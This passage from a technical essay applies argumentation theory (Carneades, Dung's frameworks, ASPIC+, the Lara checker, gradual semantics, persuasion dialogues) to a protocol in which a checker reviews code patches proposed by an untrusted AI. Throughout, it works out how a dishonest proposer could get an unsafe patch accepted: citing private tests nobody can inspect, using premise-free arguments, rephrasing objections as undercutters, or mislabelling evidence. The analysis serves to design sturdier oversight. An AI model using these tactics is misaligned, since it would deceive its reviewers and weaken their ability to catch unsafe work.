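Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, give an exact account of how strong support must be. Their model, which bears the name of a Greek sceptic and also exists as a program, takes the arguments for and against each statement (pro and con arguments) and works out which statements are acceptable. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. A statement is acceptable if it meets its proof standard, which is one of the following:

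- **Scintilla of evidence:** the statement has at least one defensible pro argument.
- **Best argument:** it has a defensible pro argument with priority over every defensible con argument.
- **Dialectical validity:** it has at least one defensible pro argument and no defensible con argument.

The standards become stricter down the list. The priorities come from outside the model, for example from a jury that finds one witness more convincing than another. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any of the standards captures a legal standard such as "beyond reasonable doubt".

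Under the scintilla standard, a statement and its negation can both be acceptable. Gordon and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the other two. The scintilla standard therefore suits deciding whether a point deserves discussion, but not a final verdict, since a checker could accept both "safe" and "not safe".

If nobody argues against a statement, a single defensible argument for it meets all three standards, however weak that argument is. This weakness matters when the proposer is untrusted, because a checker that can't examine the private tests may have no counterargument. The checker's protection has to come from the conditions under which a premise holds, which depend on the premise's type.

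| Type of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | holds only if the arguments make it acceptable | the same |
| Assumption | holds | holds only if the arguments make it acceptable |
| Exception | blocks the argument only if the arguments make the exception acceptable | the same |

These rules apply until someone decides to accept or reject the statement, after which the model follows the decision.

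If "private tests show no problem" is an ordinary premise, it fails under all three standards, because the proposer has given no argument for it. If it is an assumption, it holds until the checker questions it, which a tired checker might not do. The model also allows arguments with no premises, which are always defensible because they have no premises that can fail. A proposer could use such an empty argument to support its claim about the tests. Carneades doesn't define a protocol, so whoever writes one should allow empty arguments only for material that the checker can inspect.

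### Who must answer a critical question

People often rely on standard patterns of argument, such as "an expert says so, therefore it is plausible". Each pattern comes with critical questions. For expert opinion, Walton asks: Is the source credible as an expert? Is the subject within the source's field? Does the testimony imply the conclusion? Is the source reliable? Do other experts agree? Does evidence support the conclusion?

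Theorists disagree about what happens when someone questions an argument. Some hold that the argument fails until its author answers, which makes it easy to obstruct a sound argument because the questioner needs no evidence. Others hold that the questioner must first bring some evidence of a problem, which protects a bad argument if only its author has that evidence.

Gordon and colleagues choose between these views question by question. The ordinary premises are that the source is an expert in the right field and made the statement. The assumptions are that the expert is credible and based the statement on evidence, and the author must answer as soon as the challenger asks about them. The exceptions are that the expert is unreliable or disagrees with other experts, and the challenger must support these. The reason is access to evidence, since it is easier to produce one instance of dishonesty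 than to prove that there has never been any.

The same principle suggests a different allocation for a language model. The proposer knows whether its private tests used negative values, so it should have to say so. Whether the proposer has misreported tests before would normally be an exception for the checker to prove. But a checker meeting the model for the first time has no records to search, while the company that built the model may have thousands. If that company is also responsible for the proposer's side of the case, it seems better to treat reliability as an assumption that the company must support on request. Gordon and colleagues allow this, since they regard the type of each premise as a policy choice that depends on the field.

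### Same evidence, opposite verdicts

Gordon and colleagues use a murder trial, an example from earlier work by Prakken and Sartor, to show how much the allocation of the burden of proof can matter. In California, murder is killing with malice, but self-defence is an exception. The defence has accepted the killing and the malice. At this stage the scintilla standard applies to every statement, and "murder" is acceptable.

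The defence calls a witness who says the victim attacked the accused with a knife. This meets the burden of production for self-defence, and "murder" is no longer acceptable. The prosecution's own witness then says the accused had time to run away. Suppose neither witness is more convincing than the other.

In a criminal case, the prosecution must persuade the jury that there was no self-defence. In the model, "self-defence" therefore stays acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. If the two tie, the murder charge fails. In a civil case, the defence must persuade the court that there was self-defence, so "self-defence" is acceptable only if an argument for it has priority over the argument against it. If the two tie, the exception fails and the argument about the killing succeeds.

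A tie in a code review works the same way. Suppose a public test suggests that an earlier function filters out negative values, the checker's reading of the code suggests that some get through, and neither is clearly more convincing. The patch passes if the checker has to establish the flaw as an exception, but fails if the proposer has to establish that no negative values get through. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) concludes more generally, from a related formal model, that assigning the burden can settle a conflict that would otherwise stay undecided.

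### Rejecting by default

Under default rejection, the checker accepts a claim only if the proposer has met the burden of persuasion. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues, for example, rejects when the rounds run out. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (Solum, 1994) discusses burdens of proof as a device for dealing with uncertainty. A checker needs such a device because it has to do something with the patch even if it can't tell whether the patch is safe.

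Some courts use the opposite default. Prakken and Sartor describe a "burden of contesting" in Dutch and Italian civil procedure, under which the judge must accept an uncontested factual claim even without evidence. This default, like DC's rule that silence counts as consent, is better suited to two parties who both know the facts than to a reviewer who may not have read the whole patch.

Rejecting claims by default also gives the proposer a reason to make them easier to check. If unverifiable claims pass, a dishonest proposer will make more of them, and an honest one has no reason to write a public test.

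Rejecting unproven claims by default means losing some true ones. Imagine 1,000 patches, of which 950 are safe, and a checker that can verify 700 of the safe ones. The other 300 consist of 250 safe patches and 50 unsafe ones that the checker can't tell apart. Default rejection loses the 250 to keep out the 50, which is worthwhile only if merging an unsafe patch does more than five times as much harm as losing a safe one. That seems likely for a bug that might leak data. If only 5 of the 300 were unsafe, merging an unsafe patch would have to do more than 59 times as much harm, and a cautious reviewer might reasonably prefer to look for better tests or merge the patches behind a safeguard.

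An honest proposer that really did run private tests could object that it has done nothing wrong. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish an attitudinal burden, which is to have sufficient evidence for a proposition, from a dialectical burden, which is to provide arguments for it. The honest proposer has met the attitudinal burden but not the dialectical one. The checker can enforce only the dialectical burden, because it can't see what evidence the proposer has.

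A more general objection is that one-sided burdens need a special justification. *Putting the burden of proof in its place* (2008) argues that one view wins by default only in exceptional cases, and that everyone in a reasoned discussion must generally give reasons for their claims. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, looks to the law for help and concludes that rules assigning the burden by the form of a claim, by degree of belief or by consequences all fail. These objections are stronger against a philosopher who wants to win an argument by default than against a reviewer, who needs a policy for merging code rather than a verdict on which view is true. They still suggest that a designer should defend default rejection by its practical effects in the particular system, as in the example of the 1,000 patches, and not as a principle of reason.

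### "Not accepted" does not mean "false"

According to Prakken and Sartor, an unmet burden of proof means that a rational fact finder is not convinced, to the required degree, that the statement is true. The fact finder need not be convinced that it is false, so a patch refused for this reason may still be safe.

This distinction is easy to lose in software. In Carneades, a statement that fails its proof standard is "not acceptable", but deciding that a statement is "rejected" automatically makes its negation "accepted". A statement whose burden is unmet should therefore stay open. If a programmer recorded every failed claim as rejected, a patch with too little evidence of safety would enter the record as unsafe, and later arguments could use that as a premise.

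The wording of a claim can also reverse the effect of the default. Suppose a security tool claims that a patch is unsafe and fails to prove it. If the system treats the claim as false, it has accepted that the patch is safe, although nobody has shown this. A proposer could exploit this by asking the checker to show that a deleted bounds check was necessary, instead of showing that deleting it was safe. It is safer to attach the default to the action, so that the patch stays out unless someone shows that it is safe, regardless of which side spoke first or how they phrased the question.

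### Whether every assertion needs a defence

A checker that applied default rejection to every statement would accept nothing, since it could challenge each reason in turn. Courts avoid this with judicial notice, which lets them accept facts that no reasonable person would doubt. Walton remarks that without it, even the simplest case might take years. His set of agreed common knowledge serves the same purpose in a dialogue. In the weaker version, a player may question an item but nobody has to support it, while in the stronger version players may not challenge it at all.

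The stronger version saves more time, but it also makes mistakes permanent, because neither party can prove an agreed statement false during the dialogue. Even a belief that everyone on the team shares, such as that the caller's checks are complete, should stay out of the set, because people would not test something they all believe.

Philosophers disagree about whether some assertions are exempt from the burden of proof without prior agreement. Walton reports that Robert Brandom makes exceptions for statements such as "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers". Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, calls this position dialectical foundationalism and also attributes it to Jonathan Adler, Adam Leite and Michael Williams. On their view, whoever doubts such an assertion bears the burden of proof. Rescorla defends a broadly egalitarian position, on which speakers must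 defend any assertion that someone challenges.

The obvious objection to egalitarianism is that it allows an endless series of questions, since each reason can be challenged in turn. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, Rescorla replies that this regress is not worrying, and he combines his view of dialogue with a foundationalist view of justification. A person may then be justified in a belief that rests on no further reasons and still owe a reason to someone who challenges it. In *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, Rhode (2017) finds the existing arguments for and against egalitarianism unsuccessful, and asks instead which rule has better practical consequences for philosophical discussion.

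Asking about consequences also seems right for a proposer-checker system. Brandom's exemption would be risky if the proposer could claim it just by asserting something. "I have private tests" and "I have ten fingers" are both reports about the speaker's own situation, but anyone in the room can count the fingers. A list of exempt statements that the checker approves beforehand keeps most of the convenience of foundationalism, and the proposer can't add to it during the review. For all other statements, the egalitarian rule is safer, and the checker's time limits the number of challenges in practice.

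### Whether model judges withhold a verdict when they may

Default rejection depends on the checker saying when a claim hasn't met its burden. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether language models do this when the instructions allow it. The models judged 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The dataset labels the evidence as mixed for 150 claims, insufficient for 35, supporting for 50 and refuting for 50. The models received the evidence that human annotators had gathered, so a failed search could not explain a mistake. They could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting".

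One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. Overall, the panel chose "supports" or "refutes" for 28 of the 150 mixed claims (18.7%) and 6 of the 35 insufficient ones (17%). The table gives the corresponding rates for four newer models working alone, and the results of two variations on the mixed claims.

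| Judge | Mixed evidence | Insufficient evidence | Mixed, with neutral instructions | Mixed, after listing evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% | 38.9% |

The standard instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. They described four situations that called for it, told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. With neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, every judge took a side on about 60% of the mixed claims. Judges may therefore make little use of an "undecided" option if a protocol merely offers it.

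The judges could often identify the conflict when asked. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 mixed claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They rarely found both in one-sided claims that they had judged correctly (7.5% and 11.6%). The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so little can be concluded from their results. Because the question itself directs attention to conflict, the answers don't show that the models were considering it when they gave their verdicts.

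Asking the judge to list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 unwarranted verdicts on mixed claims but added 11 false reports of conflict on one-sided claims. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a panel's verdict had a similar tradeoff. The panel took sides on 10% of mixed claims instead of 18.7%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

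The dataset's labels are open to dispute. Xu began a human review in which two people judged 20 of the claims using the same written guide. One thought three claims should keep a "conflicting" verdict, and the other chose two different claims. Xu didn't complete the review and presents every rate as a comparison with the dataset's labels. The sample of 35 insufficient claims is also small. The large effect of the instructions is more reliable than any single rate, because Xu compared the same claims under both versions of the instructions.

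Xu argues for separating the component that proposes a verdict from the one that authorises it. The experiments only partly support this, since a controller that combined the panel's confidence with a check for mixed evidence did not reliably beat a simple confidence threshold. A more modest approach could tie the two undecided verdicts to the burdens of production and persuasion. "Not enough information" means that neither side has produced adequate evidence, so the checker should ask for more. "Conflicting" means that both sides have evidence and neither has prevailed. More of the same evidence may not help, so the protocol should apply the burden of persuasion instead of leaving the model to pick a side.

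## Abstract argumentation: which claims survive a set of objections

To apply a burden of persuasion, a checker has to know which arguments survive the objections. This is hard to tell once the objections have replies and those replies have objections of their own. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) treats the problem as a question about graphs. It defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. The content of the arguments plays no role, so which ones survive depends only on the pattern of attacks.

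Dung wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In one example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the other government because it doesn't recognise his, and the second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. Each argument attacks the other, so neither speaker is ahead. The first then says that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify his government's refusal to recognise it. If nobody replies, he has won under Dung's theory, whether or not the accusation is true.

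### Defence and extensions

A set of arguments S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that argument. S is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so someone who held exactly those arguments could answer every objection to them in the graph.

The characteristic function F takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

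F(S) = {X in AR : S defends X}

F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing attacks, because they need no defence. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend, and so on. In a finite framework the set eventually stops growing, and the result is the grounded extension. It is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

Dung also defined less cautious choices. A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is preferred, but a preferred extension may not be stable. For example, if a framework's only argument attacks itself, the empty set is a preferred extension and there is no stable one. Caminada notes in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* that a finite framework always has exactly one grounded extension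 and at least one preferred extension.

Caminada also presents these choices as labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. The grounded extension corresponds to the labelling that leaves the most arguments undecided.

A standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One argument is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The other is that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, because each argument defends itself by attacking the other. A checker that doesn't trust the proposer should probably use the grounded extension, since an argument can belong to a preferred extension just by attacking its attacker, even if nothing else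 supports it.

### Computing the patch example

In the patch example, A says that the patch is safe, B that it removes a bounds check, C that the caller does the check, and D that the caller's check misses negative values. B attacks A, and C attacks B. C and D contradict each other, so each attacks the other. (A came without a reason, so the graph has no attack from A back to B.)

Each of the four arguments has an attacker, so F(∅) and the grounded extension are both empty. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B, D}. In the first, C defends A by defeating B, and defends itself by countering D's attack. In the second, D defends B by defeating C. Both sets are also stable. A checker using grounded semantics would leave the patch undecided, and a default-rejection rule would then reject it.

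Now the proposer adds E, that private tests show otherwise. E attacks D, and nothing attacks E because the checker can't examine the tests.

| Step | Arguments accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | nothing attacks it |
| 2 | C, E | E defeats D, the only attacker of C |
| 3 | A, C, E | C defeats B, the only attacker of A |
| 4 | A, C, E | nothing changes, so the process stops |

The grounded extension is {A, C, E}. It is now also the only preferred and only stable extension, so choosing another of these semantics would not have excluded the patch.

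The result before E is added depends on letting C attack D. One could argue that D should attack C rather than the reverse, since anyone can confirm D by running the function with −1. The grounded extension would then be {B, D}, and A would be out. But this encoding, though more favourable to the checker, does not protect it against E, because adding E produces {A, C, E} again.

*Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) states the general rule that an argument always wins if the framework contains no argument against it. An argument may go unattacked because people looked for a flaw and found none, or because they had no way to look. The graph is the same in both cases, so a dishonest proposer does best to choose statements that nobody can test.

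This problem comes more from how the example uses the theory than from the theory itself. Dung was modelling default reasoning, in which people draw plausible conclusions as long as they have no information to the contrary. That is sensible when the arguments come from a body of knowledge that someone has already examined, but much less so when an untrusted party can add arguments at will.

### Conditions on entry and standing attacks

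One repair is to require evidence before an argument counts. Polberg and Oren (2014), in *Revisiting Support in Abstract Argumentation Systems*, observe that in law and medicine the absence of an attack is often not enough to accept an argument. A prosecutor has to prove guilt with evidence, and a diagnosis needs symptoms or test results. Their evidential systems add a support relation and a special argument, η, representing indisputable evidence. An argument is acceptable only if a chain of support connects it to η and the accepted set defends it. An attack counts only if the attacking argument also has such a chain.

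Suppose the code supports B, C and D, and nothing supports E. E's attack on D then doesn't count, and C and D are deadlocked again. A would be unacceptable in an evidential system even if nobody had objected, because it came without a reason. According to *Abstract argumentation and answer set programming* (2022), one can therefore answer an attack in such a system by denying the attacker the support it needs, as well as by defeating it directly.

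However, an entry condition can also remove the checker's objections. Suppose D had been only a suspicion that the checker couldn't yet support. The condition would have excluded D, and nothing else attacks C. If A had support, the grounded extension would then be {A, C}, and the patch would have passed. It seems safer to apply strict entry conditions to arguments that help the claim, and to let an unsupported objection at least delay acceptance.

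Another repair keeps E in the graph, but for every premise without public evidence, the protocol adds an argument U, "nobody has shown this", which attacks the premise. With U attacking E, the grounded extension is {U}. E is out, C and D are deadlocked again, and A is undecided. If the proposer later publishes a test that calls the function with −1, the test attacks U and E is accepted again.

Unlike an entry condition, the standing attack leaves a record of why E failed and what would restore it. The rule works only if the protocol limits what can attack U. Otherwise the proposer could say that an unnamed auditor has confirmed the tests, and this statement would defeat U just as E defeated D. In Carneades, an ordinary premise fails until someone supports it, so treating "private tests show no problem" as an ordinary premise has much the same effect as the standing attack. *Burden of Persuasion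 in Argumentation* instead builds the burden of persuasion into the labelling step.

### ASPIC+ and the three kinds of attack

Abstract frameworks don't explain why one argument attacks another. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) describes how to build arguments from premises and rules and then work out the attacks between them. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, whereas a defeasible rule only creates a presumption. Premises are either axioms, which nobody may attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack.

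Modgil and Prakken give the example of someone who believes John was in Holland Park one morning and concludes that he was in London. Jan then says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If the belief about the park is just a premise, Jan's evidence undermines the argument. If the believer inferred it from seeing John there, Jan's evidence rebuts that inference. But John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the step from what Jan said to where John was.

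In general, for two arguments X and Y:

- X undermines Y if X's conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise of Y.
- X rebuts Y if X's conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step in Y.
- X undercuts Y if X concludes that a defeasible rule used in Y does not apply.

A strict step cannot be attacked, because anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion. An attack on any other step is also an attack on every larger argument that contains that step.

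The user supplies a ranking of arguments, and a rebutting or undermining attack fails if the part it targets ranks strictly higher than the attacker. Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of the ranking. The successful attacks, which Modgil and Prakken call defeats, become the arrows of a Dung framework.

This structure changes the outcome for the patch. E now has a premise, "private tests show no problem", and a defeasible step to "negative values don't get through". E undermines D, whose premise is that they do get through. But in ASPIC+ that premise is itself an argument, and it rebuts E. If neither ranks higher, each defeats the other, and the grounded extension no longer contains E or A. Because anyone can confirm D's premise from the code, the checker can also make it an axiom, which leaves E with nothing to attack.

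A proposer can still get around this by rephrasing E. Suppose it says that private tests show the compiler inserting its own check, so one can't infer the function's behavior from the source code. This is an undercutting attack, which succeeds even if the checker ranks it lowest. Nothing in the graph contradicts it, so A is back in the grounded extension.

The way arguments are ranked can also change which claims survive. Modgil and Prakken define a last-link ordering, which compares only the last defeasible rules in two arguments, and a weakest-link ordering, which compares all their uncertain parts. They illustrate the difference with a professor who snores in the library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, which is a reason to refuse access, but being a professor is a reason to allow access. With the priorities they assume, the conclusion is to refuse access under the last-link ordering and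 to allow it under the weakest-link ordering. Some writers prefer the last-link ordering for legal rules. The weakest-link ordering seems better for facts, because a doubtful premise should weaken everything built on it.

The last-link ordering has another disadvantage for a checker, which is that it ranks an argument without defeasible rules above any argument that has one, so a bare premise beats a reasoned objection. In the patch example, "the caller does the check" would defeat D because the proposer asserted it without giving a reason.

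Rankings can also come from a model. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) have a model score the credibility of retrieved evidence. If two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. If their scores are equal, neither attacks the other, so the grounded extension can contain both.

### Lara: compulsory questions and four statuses

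*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) combines several of these repairs in Lara, a language for writing the case for a research claim in a form that a program can check. A person or an AI agent can write a Lara program, which contains claims, pieces of evidence called leaves, arguments, and attacks. Each claim pairs a sentence with a formal statement, and a human auditor has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Each leaf has a source and one of four labels: observed, attested, assumed, or certified.

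Arguments apply rules from a policy, a list that the program can use but not alter. For a strict rule, the author normally supplies a certificate that a separate proof checker accepts. Defeasible rules come with critical questions, some of which the author must answer. If an argument leaves one of these mandatory questions open, the checker rejects the whole program and reports the argument and the question.

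Lara has the same three types of attack as ASPIC+, but the policy limits them further. An author can rebut or undermine a statement only if the policy lists the two statements as contraries, and can undercut a rule only by establishing an exception that the policy lists for that rule. The story about the compiler would fail unless the policy listed it as an exception. The checker also rejects a program if one argument's conclusion is contrary to another's and the attack is missing, so an author can't omit an inconvenient attack between arguments that are in the program.

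The checker then builds a Dung framework from the complete arguments, computes the grounded extension and gives each claim a status.

| Status | Condition | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | the claim has no complete argument | supplying one |
| Justified | at least one complete argument is in | a successful attack |
| Contested | none is in, but at least one is undecided | something that breaks the deadlock |
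| Defeated | complete arguments exist, and all are out | an answer to the objection, or a new argument |

The "gap" status is Lara's main addition to the usual labels. A Dung framework has no label for a claim that nobody has argued for, because it contains only arguments.

### The running example

He and Liu's main example is a claim that a new method improves accuracy on a certain kind of data. The method scored 0.74 and the baseline 0.71. The policy's rule for controlled experiments has three mandatory questions: whether assignment was random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds on other data. The research record also contains a failed experiment in which the effect disappeared when the data changed.

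In the first run, the author has no evidence on the third question. The checker would reject a program with an incomplete argument, so the author leaves the argument out, and the claim's status is "gap". The program includes the failed experiment as a leaf, but there is no argument for it to attack.

In the second run, the author adds evidence that the effect holds on other data, which completes the argument. The author also declares that the failed experiment undercuts the argument, because the policy lists a shift in the data as an exception to the rule. Nothing attacks the failed experiment, so the argument is out and the claim is "defeated". The separate claim that 0.71 is less than 0.74 is "justified" in both runs because it depends only on arithmetic that a proof checker has confirmed.

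The change from "gap" to "defeated" is progress, because the author has answered a question and exposed the argument to a specific objection. As with E in the patch example, the failed experiment prevails because the program contains no argument against it. If the author later showed that the experiment had used faulty data, and the policy allowed that attack, the claim could recover.

In a longer example of such a recovery, He and Liu encoded three claims from a paper about making models smaller, along with reviews and replies they wrote themselves.

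| Claim | Submission | After reviews | After replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method beats the baseline on a benchmark | justified | defeated | justified |
| One component of the method is essential | gap | gap | justified |
| Training needs little memory | justified | defeated | defeated |

The replies defeated both objections to the first claim and supplied the variance measurement that the second claim lacked. The author conceded the third claim by not defending it. The policy stayed the same throughout, so each change in a claim's status comes from a change in the arguments.

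### What the proofs cover

He and Liu proved most of Lara's theory in Lean, in about 117,000 lines. The central theorem is that the status computed from the graph always agrees with a direct reading of the arguments and attacks in the program, so a translation error can't add an attack or aim one at the wrong argument. They also proved that checking always ends and that two contrary claims are never both "justified". The second of these results requires that the policy not let the conclusion of a strict rule conflict with anything.

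Lean also confirms how a single edit can change a claim's status. Adding a leaf never changes the status, because a measurement has no effect until an argument uses it. Only adding an argument can move a claim out of "gap". Of 64 combinations of edit, old status and new status, He and Liu proved that exactly 37 can occur.

A Lara policy can quarantine doubtful evidence, which removes every argument that uses it. This could help a claim by removing an objection to it. If a claim's status might depend on the quarantined evidence, the checker publishes "evidence-blocked" instead of any of the four statuses. He and Liu proved that whenever the checker publishes "justified", the claim would still be justified if the quarantined evidence were restored.

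Some results are proved only on paper, including a bound on how much work checking takes and part of the consistency theorem. The checker that people would run is a separate Haskell program. It gave the same output as the Lean version on all 673 inputs that should produce a verdict and all 66 malformed ones, which is good evidence that the two agree but not a proof. He and Liu also switched off individual checks and reran 655 inputs. Without the compulsory questions, 18 programs with incomplete support passed. He and Liu had planted these defects, so the result shows that the check works but doesn't measure how often authors would make such mistakes.

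### What "justified" leaves open

He and Liu say that a status describes the declared case for a claim and doesn't establish that the claim is true. The checker can't determine whether a measurement is accurate, whether the policy is sensible or whether the formal statement matches the sentence. In one of their examples, a debate in the philosophy of mathematics, every leaf is assumed or attested. One claim is still "justified" because a reply defeats the objection to it and nothing attacks the reply. Deleting the reply's attack on the objection changes the claim's status to "defeated".

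Lara has statuses for unsupported and disputed claims, but none for false claims or claims the checker can't test. The outcome for the patch therefore depends on how the policy treats E. Suppose A has a complete argument, the attacks are those in the graph above, and the proposer declares its private tests as an attested leaf. The policy uses a table to admit, quarantine or reject leaves according to their label and source.

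- If the table admits the leaf, E defeats D and A is "justified".
- If the table quarantines it, C and D are deadlocked and the checker publishes "evidence-blocked" for A.
- If the table rejects it, checking stops and no claim gets a status.

The table admits anything it doesn't mention, so a reviewer who forgot about private tests would get the first result. For an untrusted proposer, the default should be to exclude anything the table doesn't mention. The proposer also writes the labels, so a dishonest one could mark invented tests as observed. Somebody else would have to assign the label and the source, as with the outside log in Ghosh's message format.

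A proposer could also avoid the compulsory questions by declaring its conclusion, such as "the patch is safe", as a leaf. A leaf counts as a complete argument for whatever it states and has no critical questions, so the proposer would never use the rule that requires answers. Carneades has the same weakness in its arguments without premises.

In practice the mandatory questions may matter more than the graph. He and Liu had a model encode 60 claims from 27 research records. Of these, 48 were labelled "gap", 9 "justified", 3 "defeated" and none "contested". The encoded arguments did not satisfactorily answer 71 of the 176 mandatory questions, and for 68 of those the answer was missing rather than contradicted. No graph had more than two arguments and one attack, so there was very little for grounded semantics to resolve.

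The four-fifths figure may overstate how many claims were poorly supported, because a strict policy creates gaps. The one in the running example requires evidence from other data even for a claim about the original data. Errors in the encoding could also create gaps. A second model pass agreed with the first on the type of 14 of 18 claims, and human review was still to come. The study still suggests that a checker of AI-written research would spend more effort on missing answers than on resolving chains of objections.

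### Gradual semantics

Extensions sort arguments into a few classes, whereas gradual semantics give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Every argument starts with a base strength. Attackers then lower it and supporters raise it, by amounts that depend on their own final strengths.

Han and colleagues use a version called DF-QuAD. For an argument with base strength β, multiply together (1 − strength) for all its attackers and call the result a. Do the same for its supporters and call the result s. An empty product equals 1. The final strength is:

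- β + (1 − β)(a − s), if a is at least s
- β − β(s − a), if s is greater than a

An argument with base strength β, one attacker of strength x and no supporters therefore ends up with strength β(1 − x). The calculation starts with arguments that nothing attacks or supports, then moves to the arguments they attack or support, so it needs a graph without cycles. The patch example must therefore use the version in which D attacks C but C doesn't attack D. Suppose the checker gives A a base strength of 0.9, gives B, C and D 0.8 each, and gives E a neutral 0.5 because it can't tell whether the tests exist.

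| Argument | Base strength | Final strength without E | Final strength with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.672 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.416 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.672) ≈ 0.295 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.416) ≈ 0.526 |

When Han and colleagues apply this method to debates, they accept a claim if its final strength is at least 0.5. By that rule, E turns a clear rejection into a narrow acceptance.

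Gradual semantics handle E somewhat better than Dung's do, because an unattacked argument keeps its base strength instead of winning automatically. A designer can also give untestable statements a base strength of 0, which has the same effect as leaving them out. But this protection depends entirely on who sets the base strengths. In the methods that Han and colleagues compare, a language model often supplies them, and one earlier method, ArgRAG, gives every piece of evidence 0.5. With the numbers above, any strength over about 0.44 gets the patch accepted, so a seemingly neutral 0.5 for a statement nobody can check is already too high.

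## When winning the dialogue means that the claim is justified

A program can compute which arguments survive, but people who must rely on the result may want to argue with it. Caminada imagines a system that recommends a medicine to a doctor. The doctor objects that the patient is diabetic and could suffer side effects, and the system replies that recent studies found these to be minor. This reply is more useful to the doctor than being told that the argument belongs to the least fixed point of a function. But such an exchange justifies the recommendation only if its rules match the semantics, meaning that the proposer can win the dialogue for an argument exactly when the argument belongs to the chosen extension.

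A protocol is sound if the proposer can win only when the argument belongs to the grounded extension, and complete if the proposer can win whenever it does. Soundness depends on the argument graph, not on whether the arguments are true. "The patch is safe" entered the grounded extension as soon as the proposer mentioned its private tests, so a sound protocol would let the proposer win by citing them.

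### The 2012 persuasion game

Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* uses four moves. The proposer opens with a claim that some argument is "in", and the checker asks why. The proposer answers with a "because" move, which must justify calling an argument "in" by stating that all its attackers are "out", or calling it "out" by naming one attacker that is "in". The fourth move is to concede, which the checker does only when its earlier concessions force it to.

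An open issue is a statement that the proposer has made and the checker hasn't yet conceded. The checker always asks about the most recent open issue, and the proposer may not give an open issue as a reason. The proposer wins if the checker concedes the opening claim, and loses if the game ends without that concession.

In the patch example, B attacks A ("the patch is safe"), C attacks B, and C and D attack each other. The proposer can answer every question when it has E, the private tests, to attack D.

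| What the checker asks about | The proposer's reason |
|---|---|
| A is in | B, its only attacker, is out |
| B is out | C, which attacks B, is in |
| C is in | D, its only attacker, is out |
| D is out | E, which attacks D, is in |

Nothing attacks E, so the checker has to concede at once that E is in. The other concessions follow from the bottom of the table to the top, and the proposer wins after 14 moves.

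Without E, the game is the same until the checker asks why D is out. The only remaining attacker of D is C, but "C is in" is still an open issue, so the proposer has no legal answer and loses. It never had a choice of reply, so it couldn't have done better. If the proposer were allowed to use open issues, it could go on forever defending C by saying that D is out and defending that by saying that C is in.

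Caminada and Podlaszewski prove that every game ends, and that an argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the proposer wins at least one game for it. The proposer could still lose other games for the same argument. Suppose the proposer says that a patch is safe because it passed a test run. One objection is that the test machine was misconfigured, and another is that the run left out large inputs. The proposer can answer the second objection with the run's report, which lists large inputs, but the misconfiguration would make the report unreliable too. The machine's log shows that the configuration was correct, and nothing attacks the log, so the claim is in the grounded extension.

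If the checker asks about the configuration first, the proposer cites the log and wins. If the checker asks about large inputs first, the proposer cites the report, and the checker asks why the report should be accepted. To answer, the proposer would have to say that the misconfiguration objection is out. It can't, because it already said so when it listed the objections to its claim, and the point is still an open issue until the checker concedes it. The proposer therefore loses because of the order of the questions, even though its claim is justified.

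### Caminada's simpler game

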